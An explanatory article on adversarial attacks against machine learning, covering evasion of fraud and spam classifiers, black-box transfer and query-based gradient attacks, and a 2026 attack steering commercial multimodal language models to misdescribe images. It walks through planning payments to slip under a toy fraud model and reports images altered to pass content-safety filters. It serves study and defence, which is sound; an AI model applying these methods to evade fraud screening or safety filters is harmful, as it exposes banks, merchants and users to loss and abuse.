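# Adversarial attacks on critical machine learning decisions, and why black-box access does not prevent them

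## What does it mean to attack a decision made by machine learning?

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To catch fraudulent card payments, a bank can give a learning algorithm a large set of past payments, each marked as fraud or genuine. The algorithm adjusts the numbers in a formula until the formula separates the two about as well as it can. The fitted formula is a model, and the numbers are its weights. A model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, here "fraud" and "genuine", is a classifier.

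Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning models. By 2004, researchers had shown that they could get messages past the simple classifiers in spam filters (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2025 report cited here, is a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that provides a shared vocabulary for the field. A draft successor from NIST (2026) concentrates on AI agents.

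### Scores, thresholds and boundaries

A small invented model shows the parts. Let a be the amount of a payment in thousands of dollars, b the number of payments the sender has made in the last hour, and c the age of the account in years. The model computes

z = 0.8a + 1.2b − 0.5c − 2

and then turns z into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The result p is the score, an estimate of the probability that the payment is fraud. Large amounts and rapid payments raise it, and an old account lowers it. The system blocks the payment when p is at least 0.5, the threshold. Since p equals 0.5 exactly when z is zero, the payments with z = 0 form the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the answer switches. Here the boundary is a plane in the three-dimensional space of amounts, counts and ages.

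A $3,000 payment from an account that has already made two payments in the past hour and is one year old corresponds to the point (3, 2, 1). At this point, z = 2.3 and p = 0.91, so the system blocks the payment.

Statisticians call this type of model logistic regression. A neural network has the same parts, but with far more weights and a curved boundary. In both, the threshold is usually a business choice. A lower threshold stops more fraud but also turns away more honest customers.

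### From a payment to an action

A real system includes much more than the score. One example is Radar, the fraud screening system of the payments company Stripe. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, the model uses hundreds of risk factors about the payment, together with data from other businesses on Stripe's network, to produce a risk score from 0 to 99. By default, 65 or above means elevated risk and 75 or above means high risk. Stripe blocks high-risk payments by default, without sending them to the card network. It lets elevated-risk payments through, and merchants on some plans can have a person review them.

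Merchants also add their own rules. One example in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* sends every prepaid-card payment above $1,000 to review, whatever its score. Medium-risk payments may also trigger an extra authentication step, in which the customer's bank can ask for proof of identity. The thresholds change too. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes a control that blocks more payments while a merchant is facing a wave of fraud, then fewer afterwards. Stripe is also retiring the default block rule based on the single risk score and replacing it with settings that use separate models. Merchants later refund payments and mark them as fraudulent, and those reports are fed back to the models and to lists of blocked cards and email addresses.

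All of this together, from the input through the model and the rules and people around it to the action, is the decision process. An outsider can push on it at several points:

- **The input.** The sender picks the amount, the moment and the card.
- **The history.** Fraud models also use aggregates of past payments, and every payment the sender makes or holds back changes some of them.
- **The rules.** A prepaid purchase of $999 stays clear of the review rule above, and the sender needs to know nothing about the model to manage that.
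- **The threshold.** A burst of clumsy fraud can tighten it, so a patient attacker has a reason to keep quiet.
- **The feedback.** Reports of fraud shape later versions of the model, so anyone able to file false ones has some influence there.

The sender controls only some of a transaction's features. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides them into three groups: those the fraudster controls, such as the amount; those the fraudster knows but cannot change, such as the card number; and those the fraudster cannot see, such as the card's earlier transactions. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) mentions a feature that neither honest customers nor fraudsters generally know, the average number of frauds at a payment terminal over the last few days.

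The sender also gets little information back. The merchant can look up the score, but the person paying learns only whether the payment went through. A refusal may have come from the card issuer rather than the fraud model. Even an acceptance is provisional, because an investigator may review the payment later and block the card.

### When a decision is critical

A decision is critical when it triggers an action with safety, security, financial or legal consequences, often before any person has reviewed it. Whether a decision is critical depends more on the decision process than on the model. Fooling a fraud model achieves little if its score only colours a row in an analyst's spreadsheet, but if the score automatically blocks or releases payments, an attacker who controls it can decide which payments go through. Model outputs also trigger actions directly when an email filter delivers an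 attachment or a car brakes because its vision system has detected a stop sign.

In payments, the consequences are partly legal. Merchants who use Stripe are responsible for the payments they accept, including fraudulent ones. If the extra authentication step succeeds, liability for fraud disputes typically shifts to the card issuer. A difference of a few points in the score can therefore determine who bears a loss. Lunghi and colleagues cite an estimate that global losses from payment fraud rose from $9.84 billion in 2011 to $32.39 billion in 2020. Radar can also block a good customer. The merchant can then put that customer on an allow list, but this does not retry the lost payment.

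### Evasion

Evasion means changing an input to a model already in use so that the model makes the decision the attacker wants. Poisoning means corrupting the data used to train the model. Model extraction means reproducing a model, or its behaviour, from its outputs for many inputs. Extraction is often a step towards evasion (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025, *Securing AI Systems*).

For card fraud, the 2023 paper by Lunghi and colleagues treats evasion as the main danger. A production system handles so many transactions a day that even a large group of fraudsters would struggle to insert enough to affect its training. The paper leaves a gap in that argument, because banks retrain their models as customers' habits change, and the newest data can then have a disproportionate influence.

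An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, although its true meaning or function is unchanged. For example, a stop sign with a few stickers on it is still a stop sign, even if a model misclassifies it. Researchers usually limit the alteration with a perturbation budget. A common budget for images allows no pixel to change by more than a small amount ε, because a person looking at the image might notice a larger change.

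That reason mostly doesn't apply to payments. People investigate only a few suspicious transactions, so, as Lunghi and colleagues argue, a fraudster doesn't need to make a payment look natural to a person and only has to get past the automatic checks. The fraudster's main limits are the supply of stolen cards, which the bank may block one by one, and basic facts about payments, such as that their amounts are never negative.

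### What the attacker knows

Attacks differ most in what the attacker can see. The table gives the main levels, with what each would reveal about the toy payment.

| Level of knowledge | What the attacker sees for (3, 2, 1) | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (white-box access) | 0.8, 1.2, −0.5 and −2, and anything computable from them | An insider, or a model whose weights are public |
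| Scores | 0.91 | A cloud service that returns confidence values |
| Label only | "Blocked" | A checkout page, or a face check that returns match or no match |
| No direct answer | Nothing | Malware sent to a company whose filter the attacker cannot try out |

The lower three rows are all forms of black-box access. In the second and third the attacker can send queries, meaning inputs sent to the target in order to see its answer. The last row is the hardest setting in the survey by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, because the attacker gets no feedback from which to learn. The survey also splits the score level in two, since many services return scores only for the few likeliest classes. (With two classes, as in the toy model, one score gives away the other.)

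The number of queries an attacker can make matters as much as their content. A service may charge for each query or limit their rate, and an attacker may make fewer to avoid suspicion. By contrast, Suya and colleagues describe a model that runs on the attacker's own machine inside an encrypted enclave, which hides the weights but lets the attacker query the model without limit. Card fraud is close to the most restricted case, because every query is a real payment with a real card and the attacker can't test the system without attacking it.

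*FRAUDability* (2023), a study of which bank customers are easiest to defraud, divides an attacker's knowledge of a model into four parts: the training data, the list of features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. An attacker who has some but not all of these has gray-box knowledge. Lunghi and colleagues (2025) model a fraudster who knows how the bank builds its features but not the weights, which change over time.

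That assumption goes against a common practice in computer security, which is to design as if the attacker already knows everything. The paper accepts this principle and grants that a skilled attacker could in theory obtain any secret, for instance by tricking an employee. But it argues that such break-ins take too much work to repeat at the scale that would threaten a payment system. That is a fair point about volume, though an attacker could use a single leak of the weights for any number of frauds until the bank retrained the model.

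### What the weights give away

The gradient of a model at a given input is a list of slopes, one for each feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output rises when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. For the toy model, the gradient of z is the list of weights, (0.8, 1.2, −0.5), at every input, and anyone who has it can plan an evasion with pen and paper.

The blocked payment has z = 2.3, so the sender must bring z down by a little more than 2.3 if changing the amount or the age, or by enough whole payments if changing the count:

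- Cutting the amount alone takes a reduction of more than 2.3/0.8 = 2.875, which leaves a payment of under $125.
- Ageing the account alone takes more than 2.3/0.5 = 4.6 years.
- Waiting takes 1.2 off z for each earlier payment that drops out of the one-hour window. One is too few, since z is still 1.1 and p is 0.75. When both have dropped out, b = 0, z = −0.1 and p = 0.475, and the payment passes.

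The sender loses least by waiting, because the delay is at most an hour and the full $3,000 still moves. The general rule for a linear model like this one is to divide the size of each weight by the attacker's loss per unit of change in that feature, then change the feature with the highest ratio as far as possible.

A sender who knows the weights can also plan a series of payments. The boundary for this account lies at $3,125 when b = 0, $1,625 when b = 1 and $125 when b = 2. Starting at b = 0, the sender can make three payments, each a cent below its limit, and move almost $4,875 within the hour. Planning this requires no test payments, so the bank has nothing to notice until the money moves.

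A neural network's slopes differ from one input to the next, but someone with the weights can compute all the slopes for a given input at once by backpropagation, which is also used in training. The attacker changes the input slightly in the direction that moves the output toward the result they want, recomputes the slopes and repeats. In 2013 two groups independently found that this search works against linear models and neural networks. One group used it to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, 2017, the date of the online version).

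A single step is often enough to change a model's decision. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why using a linear model. Suppose the model has n features and weights of average magnitude m, and an attacker moves every feature by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Each change pushes the output in the same direction, so the total shift is ε × m × n. With ε fixed, the shift grows with the number of features, so small changes to an image's many pixels can add up to a large change in the output.

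They tested the method on a logistic regression model, the same type as the toy model, that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of the range between blank and ink raised the error rate to 99%, though people can still read digits altered by that much. For this type of model the method is exact, meaning no other change within the budget does more damage. Against one neural network that classified all ten digits, the same budget produced an error rate of 89.4%.

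If the attacker doesn't know the signs of the weights, the same amount of change has very little effect. When the attacker randomly chooses whether to brighten or darken each pixel, the effects mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and its typical size grows only with the square root of n. These digit images have 784 pixels, so if the weights are roughly equal in size, knowing the signs makes the change about 28 times as strong as guessing them.

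Common sense is not much of a substitute for knowing the weights either. In the toy model, anybody could guess that spacing out payments looks less suspicious, and an attacker would need the weights only to work out how long to wait and how much to send. But in the digit model, Goodfellow and colleagues observed that the most damaging pattern does not look to a person like it is related to 3s and 7s.

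### The case for hiding the model

So there is a sensible argument for keeping the model secret. Without the weights, an attacker cannot calculate the gradient, random changes to the input cancel out, and inspecting the input does not reveal which changes would alter the decision. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) notes that revealing only the final label "seemed like a potential method to hide the gradients". Checkout pages and face checks already reveal only the label, at no extra cost to their owners.

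It is less obvious whether weights are a good thing to keep secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) sets two conditions for any secret a defence relies on: its owner must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and nobody should be able to extract information about it by querying the system. A cryptographic key is designed to meet both conditions. A bank, however, can replace its model's weights only by training another model, and every answer the model gives depends on them. Keeping the weights secret as a defence relies on the assumption that an attacker who sees only those answers cannot find the change that flips the decision.

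## How can an attacker fool a model they cannot see?

For a linear model like the toy fraud model, an attacker can find that change from the answers alone. Suppose a sender knows which three features the bank uses but sees only whether each payment passes. The sender has a one-year-old account with no payments in the past hour, and starts with $2,048, the middle of the range from $0 to $4,096. If that passes, the next test is $3,072; if not, $1,024. Each answer halves the range, so twelve payments find the limit to within a dollar, at $3,125. Twelve more, each with one other payment in the past hour, find a limit of $1,625, and twelve from a two-year-old account find $3,750. Each recent payment therefore lowers the limit by $1,500 and each year of age raises it by $625. In thousands of dollars, the limit for any account is

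a = 2.5 − 1.5b + 0.625c.

This is the equation z = 0 divided by 0.8. The attacker cannot tell from the 36 answers whether the model's numbers are the ones given earlier or all twice as large, but the same payments pass either way. A real bank would be harder to test this way, if only because every test payment adds to the count b.

### Probing a spam filter

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) showed how to probe any linear classifier this way. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it accepts, and turns the first into the second one feature at a time until the classifier's answer changes. The last feature changed must have some weight, and finding it takes at most one query per feature. The attacker then adjusts that feature to find an input very close to the decision boundary. From there, changing each of the other features until the answer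 flips again gives its weight relative to the first. Finally, the attacker does what someone who knew the weights would do, and changes the feature with the most weight relative to the penalty the attacker assigns to changing it. Lowd and Meek proved that this method evades the classifier with a total penalty as close to the minimum as the attacker likes, and that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

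Spam filters are harder to fool, because a word is either in a message or not, so the attacker can't move gradually towards the boundary. Lowd and Meek proved that with such yes-or-no features, deciding whether a given word can ever affect the answer is NP-complete, meaning no fast general solution is known. But a spammer can evade the filter without solving this problem. The spammer starts from an accepted message and undoes its differences from the spam one by one, as long as the filter still accepts it. The spammer then tries to replace pairs of the remaining changes with single ones. If every word change is equally undesirable to the spammer, the result never has more than twice the minimum number of changes.

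To test the method, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and attacked each filter 1,000 times with each of three word lists. In the median successful run, the spammer changed between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter and the list, which was within 17% of the fewest changes that would have worked. The median number of test emails ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, and the worst run took almost 6.5 million. In 16.3% of the runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, the attack could not start because no swap of words in the body of the email changed the filter's classification. Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and expected that a spammer with some knowledge of the field could manage with far fewer test emails.

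*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers for which one of the two classes is a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. The paper showed that an attacker can evade such a classifier with close to the smallest change to the input that would work, without reconstructing the classifier's boundary. Neither class is generally convex in a neural network, so these guarantees don't cover neural networks. Attacks on them exploited a different weakness, which researchers came across while studying how the networks work.

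### Adversarial examples that carry over

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and a third network on the second. Then they altered test digits as little as they could until the first network got every one wrong, and gave the altered digits to the other two networks.

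The network trained on the same half got 26.2% of the altered digits wrong. The network trained on the other half got 5.9% wrong, compared with 2.4% for digits with random noise of about the same strength. This small effect became much larger when Szegedy and colleagues kept the direction of each change but increased its average size from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where blank is 0 and full ink is 1. The error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while the rate for random noise of that strength stayed under 3%.

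An adversarial example transfers when it also fools a model other than the one it targets. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes transfer between models, between machine learning techniques, and even between tasks, such as from a network that outlines objects to one that detects them.

An attacker without the target's weights can therefore train their own model for the same task, called a substitute, use its gradient to make adversarial examples against it, and send those examples to the target. In early versions of this attack, training a decent substitute could take tens of thousands of labelled examples, which are expensive to collect.

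### Letting the target label the data

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, which appeared in its final form in 2017, removed that drawback by using the target itself to label the data. Their attacker has label-only access and proceeds as follows:

1. Collect a small set S of plausible inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a design for the substitute F. It has to suit the task but does not have to match the target. For images, a convolutional network (the standard type for pictures at the time) will do.
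3. Send each new input x to the target and record its label, O(x).
4. Train F on the labelled set.
5. Make a new input from each old one and add it to the set.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for several rounds.
7. Make adversarial examples for F and send them to the target.

The rule for step 5 is

S' = {x + λ·sgn(J_F[O(x)]) : x ∈ S} ∪ S.

J_F is the Jacobian of the substitute, a table with the slope of every class score with respect to every pixel. J_F[O(x)] is the row for the class the target assigned to x, and sgn keeps only the signs of the slopes. With a step size λ of 0.1, each existing digit image produces a new one in which every pixel is 0.1 lighter or darker, whichever raises the substitute's score for that class.

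The attacker needs a rule like this because there are too many possible images to query them all. Even if each of the 784 pixels could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 images. Papernot and colleagues also tried querying the target with random noise, but the substitutes failed to learn from the answers, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit. Their rule chooses queries near real digits, in the directions in which the substitute's output changes fastest, because that is where the substitute needs the most examples to match the target.

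Since every input produces one more, the set doubles each round. A starting set of n inputs becomes n·2^ρ after ρ rounds, so 100 digits become 102,400 after ten. Papernot and colleagues reduced this by letting the set double for the first σ rounds and then adding only κ new inputs per round, chosen at random. The total is then n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds starting from the same 100 digits take 3,600 queries. They also found that the substitute imitated the target better when they reversed the sign of λ every few rounds. For one neural network, this raised agreement between substitute and target on test digits from 78% to 89%.

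For the last step they mostly used the fast gradient sign method, which is the single-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues described earlier. The adversarial example is

x* = x + ε·sgn(∇c(F, x, y)),

where c measures how badly F does on the correct label y, and ∇c is its gradient. The only difference from a white-box attack is that the gradient comes from the substitute.

### MetaMind, Amazon and Google

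The first target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that automatically trained neural networks on data its customers uploaded. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and 36 hours later had access to a network with 94.97% accuracy. They could query it for labels, but MetaMind gave them no information about its design or weights.

They attacked MetaMind's network twice, starting once with 150 digits from the MNIST test set and once with 100 digits they wrote themselves on a laptop trackpad. Both attacks ran for six rounds, which turns 100 digits into 6,400 labelled inputs. Neither substitute was very accurate, with the first reaching 81.20% and the second 67.00%. Yet with ε = 0.3, MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the examples made with the first substitute and 78.72% of those made with the second.

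The size of the change alone doesn't explain this. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, random noise of about that strength made two small digit networks misclassify only 5.0% and 4.3% of images. The trackpad digits came from outside MNIST, so the attack did not depend on having a sample of the target's data.

For a second experiment, which used photographs of 43 types of German road signs, Papernot and colleagues trained the target themselves. The starting sets were larger, at 500 and 1,000 images, and grew to 32,000 and 64,000 after six doublings. At ε = 0.3, between 64.24% and 69.03% of the adversarial examples fooled the target. The substitute that started with 500 images was the least accurate, at 60.12%, but its examples fooled the target at least as often as the others' did.

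They then tested services from Amazon and Google that automatically trained classifiers, not necessarily neural networks. Both produced digit classifiers with about 92% accuracy. Amazon's service also returned probabilities, which the attackers ignored to keep the attack label-only. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that each service misclassified at ε = 0.3, for two types of substitute.

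| Queries | Amazon, neural network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, neural network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The 800-query attacks are also the main result of a companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016). Amazon's documentation later showed that its model was a logistic regression, which helps explain why a logistic regression substitute did so well against it. The three researchers never found out what kind of model Google used.

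These success rates are weaker evidence about attacks on real decisions than they seem. Telling ten digits apart is an easy task, and the targets still had error rates of 5% to 8%, although Goodfellow and colleagues had already got below 1% on MNIST in 2014. The changes were also large, with each pixel moving by up to 30% of the range from blank to ink. Smaller changes transferred less often in a local test of one substitute, where 22.35% of the examples transferred at ε = 0.25, against 85.22% at ε = 0.5. Papernot and colleagues had also created all the targets themselves, in their own accounts and from public data, so no one was defending the targets against them.

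Attacks have succeeded against hosted models whose design and weights had not leaked. Transfer attacks have since worked against the model that identifies file types for Gmail. They also get around gradient masking, a defence that flattens the target's own gradient, because the attacker can still use the substitute model's gradient.

### Why a poor copy is good enough

It seems odd that a substitute that misreads a third of all digits can be such a good guide to attacking another model. A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose that the target has n weights of roughly equal size m, and that the attacker moves each feature by ε according to the sign of the substitute's weight. If a share q of those signs match the target's, the target's output shifts by

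ε × m × n × (2q − 1).

If all the signs match, the shift equals the full white-box shift, and if half of them match, the changes cancel out. With 784 pixels and 60% of the signs matching, the shift is a fifth of the full one, or 5.6 times the typical shift from random guessing. The substitute only has to match somewhat more than half the signs, and a larger ε makes up for the rest. This fits the jump Szegedy and colleagues saw when they enlarged their changes.

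Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer in much this way, proposing that neural networks trained for the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, so their weights point in similar directions. When the researchers increased ε step by step along the gradient's direction, they found that the errors filled one continuous stretch. Any step that is long enough and points roughly the right way ends up in that stretch. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare points scattered densely among ordinary inputs, like the rational numbers among the reals, which would make it surprising for two models to share them.

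In one experiment, twelve networks that differed only in their random choices during training voted on each digit. Adversarial examples made for just one of the twelve made the vote wrong 87.9% of the time, compared with 91.1% for examples made for the whole group. Averaging models hardly helps if they have similar slopes.

Goodfellow and colleagues also checked whether different types of model make the same mistakes. When a neural network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the neural network and a much less linear model, the figure was 54.3%. The baseline should be higher than the 11% expected from picking evenly among the nine wrong digits, because models tend to put altered digits in a few classes (MetaMind's network classified most of them as 4s and 8s). Two models can then agree without having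 similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves said that the linear account explains only part of the transfer.

For each pixel, Papernot and colleagues counted how often the substitute's and the target's gradients were both positive, and compared that with what they would expect if the two were independent. A pair of random sign patterns had a chi-squared score of 596, while the nine substitutes scored between 61,403 and 88,813 against the target, so the gradients are certainly related. But the score is a poor predictor of how well an attack will work. The substitute with the lowest score had the highest transfer rate of the nine, 75.74%, and the one with the highest score reached only 61.17%. Their maps of where the signs agree are more informative. The agreement is concentrated in the middle of the image, where the ink is. It grows over the rounds of training and covers fewer pixels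 for the substitutes that transfer less.

Tramèr and colleagues, in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), found about 25 independent directions that an attacker can use at a given input, and two models shared a large part of the space they span. They also found that the decision boundaries of different models lie close together, even in directions unrelated to an attack, so an input well past one boundary is usually past the other too. This describes the overlap more exactly than comparing gradients does, but it doesn't explain why the boundaries are so close.

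The training data may explain why an attacker can fool a model they cannot see. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) summarises the proposal by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that models are vulnerable because their training data contain "non-robust features", patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. Any model that fits the data well will pick up many of the same patterns, whatever its design. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a model misclassified them, labelled each image with the class the model had mistaken it for, and trained a new model on these images. Every label looked wrong to a person, but the new model still classified ordinary images much better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns useful on real data.

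This account is compatible with the others, since shared patterns in the data would give different models similar gradients. It also fits the split-half experiment, in which transfer was much stronger between networks trained on the same images. It is less useful for predicting how much transfer to expect between two particular models.

How well an attack transfers seems to depend partly on the complexity of the models. Demontis and colleagues, in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019), concluded that success depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is, with simpler substitutes generally transferring better. A complex substitute has many irregularities of its own, and an attack tuned to them doesn't carry over to the target. The results from Amazon and Google agree only in part. With 800 queries, the logistic regression substitute was better against both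 services, but with 6,400 the neural network was slightly better against Amazon and clearly better against Google. Szegedy and colleagues got their best transfer from a heavily simplified linear classifier, but its adversarial examples had more than twice the distortion of those from their neural networks, which alone could explain the difference.

### When transfer is weak

Adversarial examples do not always transfer between models. The survey *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites experiments in which some did not, and notes that the basic reasons for transfer are still poorly understood.

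The type of model makes a large difference. In their companion paper, Papernot and colleagues trained five types of digit classifier and tried examples made for each type on the others. Of the examples made for a logistic regression, 91.43% fooled a support vector machine (which places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples on either side) and 87.42% fooled a decision tree (which classifies by a sequence of yes-or-no tests). The neural network was fooled least, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the examples made for the decision tree were changed less than a tenth as much as most of the others. Still, 38.27% is far below the 84.24% at MetaMind, where the attackers used a slightly larger ε and a substitute trained on the target's own answers.

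A model that is hard to imitate can still be easy to fool. Neural network substitutes agreed with the decision tree on only about half of the test digits, compared with 77% to 83% for the other types of model, but the tree was the easiest of the five to fool with examples made for other models. Some substitutes are useless. A support vector machine trained on the neural network's answers agreed with the network on 11.98% of digits, about what guessing would achieve.

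The design of a neural network substitute also matters. In tests by Papernot and colleagues at ε = 0.4, the three substitutes without convolutional layers had transfer rates of 43% to 54%, and the other six had 61% to 76%, although the researchers call the effect of design limited. Training the target on adversarial examples can stop the attack almost completely. When Papernot and colleagues did this with ε = 0.3, the same value the attacker later used, only 1.31% of the substitute's examples fooled the target.

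In all these experiments, any wrong answer counted as a success. Causing one particular wrong answer is harder. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* reports that a large study by Liu and colleagues (2017) easily found examples whose errors transferred to other models, but those models rarely gave the label the attacker had chosen. The survey adds that this difficulty gives most security systems little protection. A malware detector has only two answers, so any error on a malicious file labels it "harmless", as the attacker wanted. The same is true of a fraud model.

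### Choosing what a multimodal model sees

By 2026, attackers could also use transfer to make much larger models give a particular wrong answer. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested an attack called VISTA on multimodal language models, which take images as well as text and answer in words. The attacker alters a source image, such as a panda, so that the model describes it as if it were a chosen target image, such as a dog.

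The attacker in VISTA uses eight publicly available image encoders instead of training a substitute model. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers representing its content. The attack repeatedly adjusts the source image until its numbers resemble those of the target image in all eight encoders. The attacker can start without querying the commercial models, but the attack relies on those models having learned to represent images in a similar way to the encoders.

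Queries have a smaller role. The attacker uses them to find where in the image a change will have the most effect. The attacker covers part of the source image with a grey square and asks the model three questions: one neutral, one asking whether the target object is present and one suggesting that it is. The attacker then gives a larger share of the perturbation budget to the regions where covering the image changes the answers most or makes the model most likely to accept the suggestion. Each square requires three queries, and the attacker uses one more to get a description of the unaltered image, so 20 squares take 61 queries and 40 take 121. In one version of the attack, these questions go to the commercial model itself. In the other, they go to Qwen3-VL, an open model on the attacker's own computer, and the attacker does not query the commercial model until the image is finished.

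To measure success, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy have the commercial model describe both the altered image and the target image. An automated judge, GPTScore, rates how similar the two descriptions are, and a rating of 0.3 or more counts as a success. The table gives the success rates over 100 pairs of images and shows how they change with a stricter threshold or a smaller perturbation budget.

| Version of the test | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
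|---|---|---|---|
| No queries to the commercial model | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| 61 queries per image | 90% | 79% | 59% |
| 121 queries per image | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 121 queries, rating of at least 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 121 queries, rating of at least 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 121 queries, half the perturbation budget | 82% | 46% | 5% |

Three people who did not know the judge's verdicts assessed 300 of the model descriptions from the version without queries. By majority vote, 77.7% matched the intended content, compared with 79.3% according to the judge. So although a threshold of 0.3 sounds lenient, most of the successes are real, in the sense that a person would say the model is describing the wrong scene. The rates fall quickly as the threshold rises, and the descriptions often miss finer details. With 121 queries, they contained all three keywords chosen for the target image in only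 22%, 17% and 13% of cases.

The attack that used 61 queries did slightly worse than the one that used none. However, the attack without queries had an advantage, since it used 40 grey squares on the local model while the other used 20 on the commercial one. With 100 pairs, gaps of two to five points could also easily be chance. Either way, querying the real target was not essential. VISTA's probing made little difference against GPT-5, which two earlier attacks using only public encoders had already fooled in 96% and 92% of cases. It made a large difference against Claude, which the same two attacks fooled in 9% and 20% of cases.

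An older method, which makes an image with a single public encoder and then adjusts it using the target's answers, had success rates of 1%, 0% and 0% with the same 61 queries. With VISTA, 121 queries cost between 15 and 21 cents per image.

The standard perturbation limit allows each colour value to change by up to 16 steps out of 255, about 6% of the range, compared with 30% in the digit experiments. With a limit of 4 steps, the success rates with 121 queries fell to 26%, 11% and 1%. The attack also controls only the model's description of an image, and a false description, such as calling a panda a dog, becomes dangerous only if some decision process acts on it.

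## How much can an attacker learn from the model's answers alone?

Most of the attacks on neural networks described so far took their gradients from a second model. An attacker who can query the target often enough doesn't need a second model, because they can estimate the target's gradients from its answers.

### Measuring a slope with two queries

Suppose the toy fraud model returned its score to the sender of the blocked $3,000 payment. The sender tries $2,900 and $3,100, keeps everything else the same, and gets scores of 0.902 and 0.915. The score therefore rises by about 0.066 per thousand dollars. This is the method of finite differences, which estimates the slope for feature i as

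[f(x + he_i) − f(x − he_i)] / 2h.

Here f(x) is the score for input x, h is a small step (0.1 in the example, or $100), and e_i is a change of one unit in feature i alone. If the scores are not rounded, the sender can convert each score p back to z = ln(p/(1 − p)) and use the same two answers to calculate a slope of exactly 0.8, which is the model's weight for the amount.

Estimating a gradient takes six queries for a model with three features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one full gradient takes 301,056 queries, two for each value, and the attacker needs a new gradient after every step. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports that the image recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, a single gradient would have cost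 about $720.

### Getting by with fewer queries

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, faced this problem with Inception-v3, which takes slightly larger images and needs 536,406 queries per gradient. They measured the slopes for a few pixels at a time and changed those pixels immediately, without waiting for the full gradient, and gave priority to the pixels that seemed to matter most. They also searched for a coarse change with fewer values and enlarged it to fit the image. The attack worked but still needed many queries. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, counted around 1.5 million for a handwritten digit.

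Bhagoji and colleagues put the pixels into random groups of eight and changed each group together. Two queries then give the average slope of a group, which the attacker uses for all eight pixels. For a digit with 784 pixels, a gradient takes 196 queries instead of 1,568. The estimate is less accurate because slopes with opposite signs in the same group partly cancel. With a single step at ε = 0.3, the full gradient fooled a digit classifier on 92.9% of images and the grouped one on 61.5%. With 40 small steps and new measurements before each, the full gradient succeeded on 100% of images using 62,720 queries per image, and the grouped one on 98.4% using about 8,000.

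The researchers also attacked two Clarifai models that screen images for unwanted content. Using around 200 queries and a minute per image, they got 20 out of 21 images past the model that detects "not safe for work" material. The other model labeled a picture of a drug and a syringe "drug" with a score of 1.0. After 197 queries, it labeled an altered version "safe" with a score of 0.67, although a person can still see what the picture shows. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the images themselves.

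A service can make its scores less useful by rounding them. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded a model's scores to two decimal places, none of their attacks succeeded more than 28.0% of the time. But they had not adjusted the attacks for the rounding. In the toy model, rounding hides the effect of changing the amount by $10, since the rounded score is 0.91 either way. If the sender tries $2,000 and $4,000 instead, the rounded scores are 0.82 and 0.96, which give an estimated weight of 0.83, close to the true 0.8.

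Ilyas and colleagues used random directions instead of groups. The attacker draws a random pattern u that covers the whole image, adds a little of it, then subtracts the same amount, and compares the two scores. The estimated gradient is an average of n such patterns, each weighted by the slope along it:

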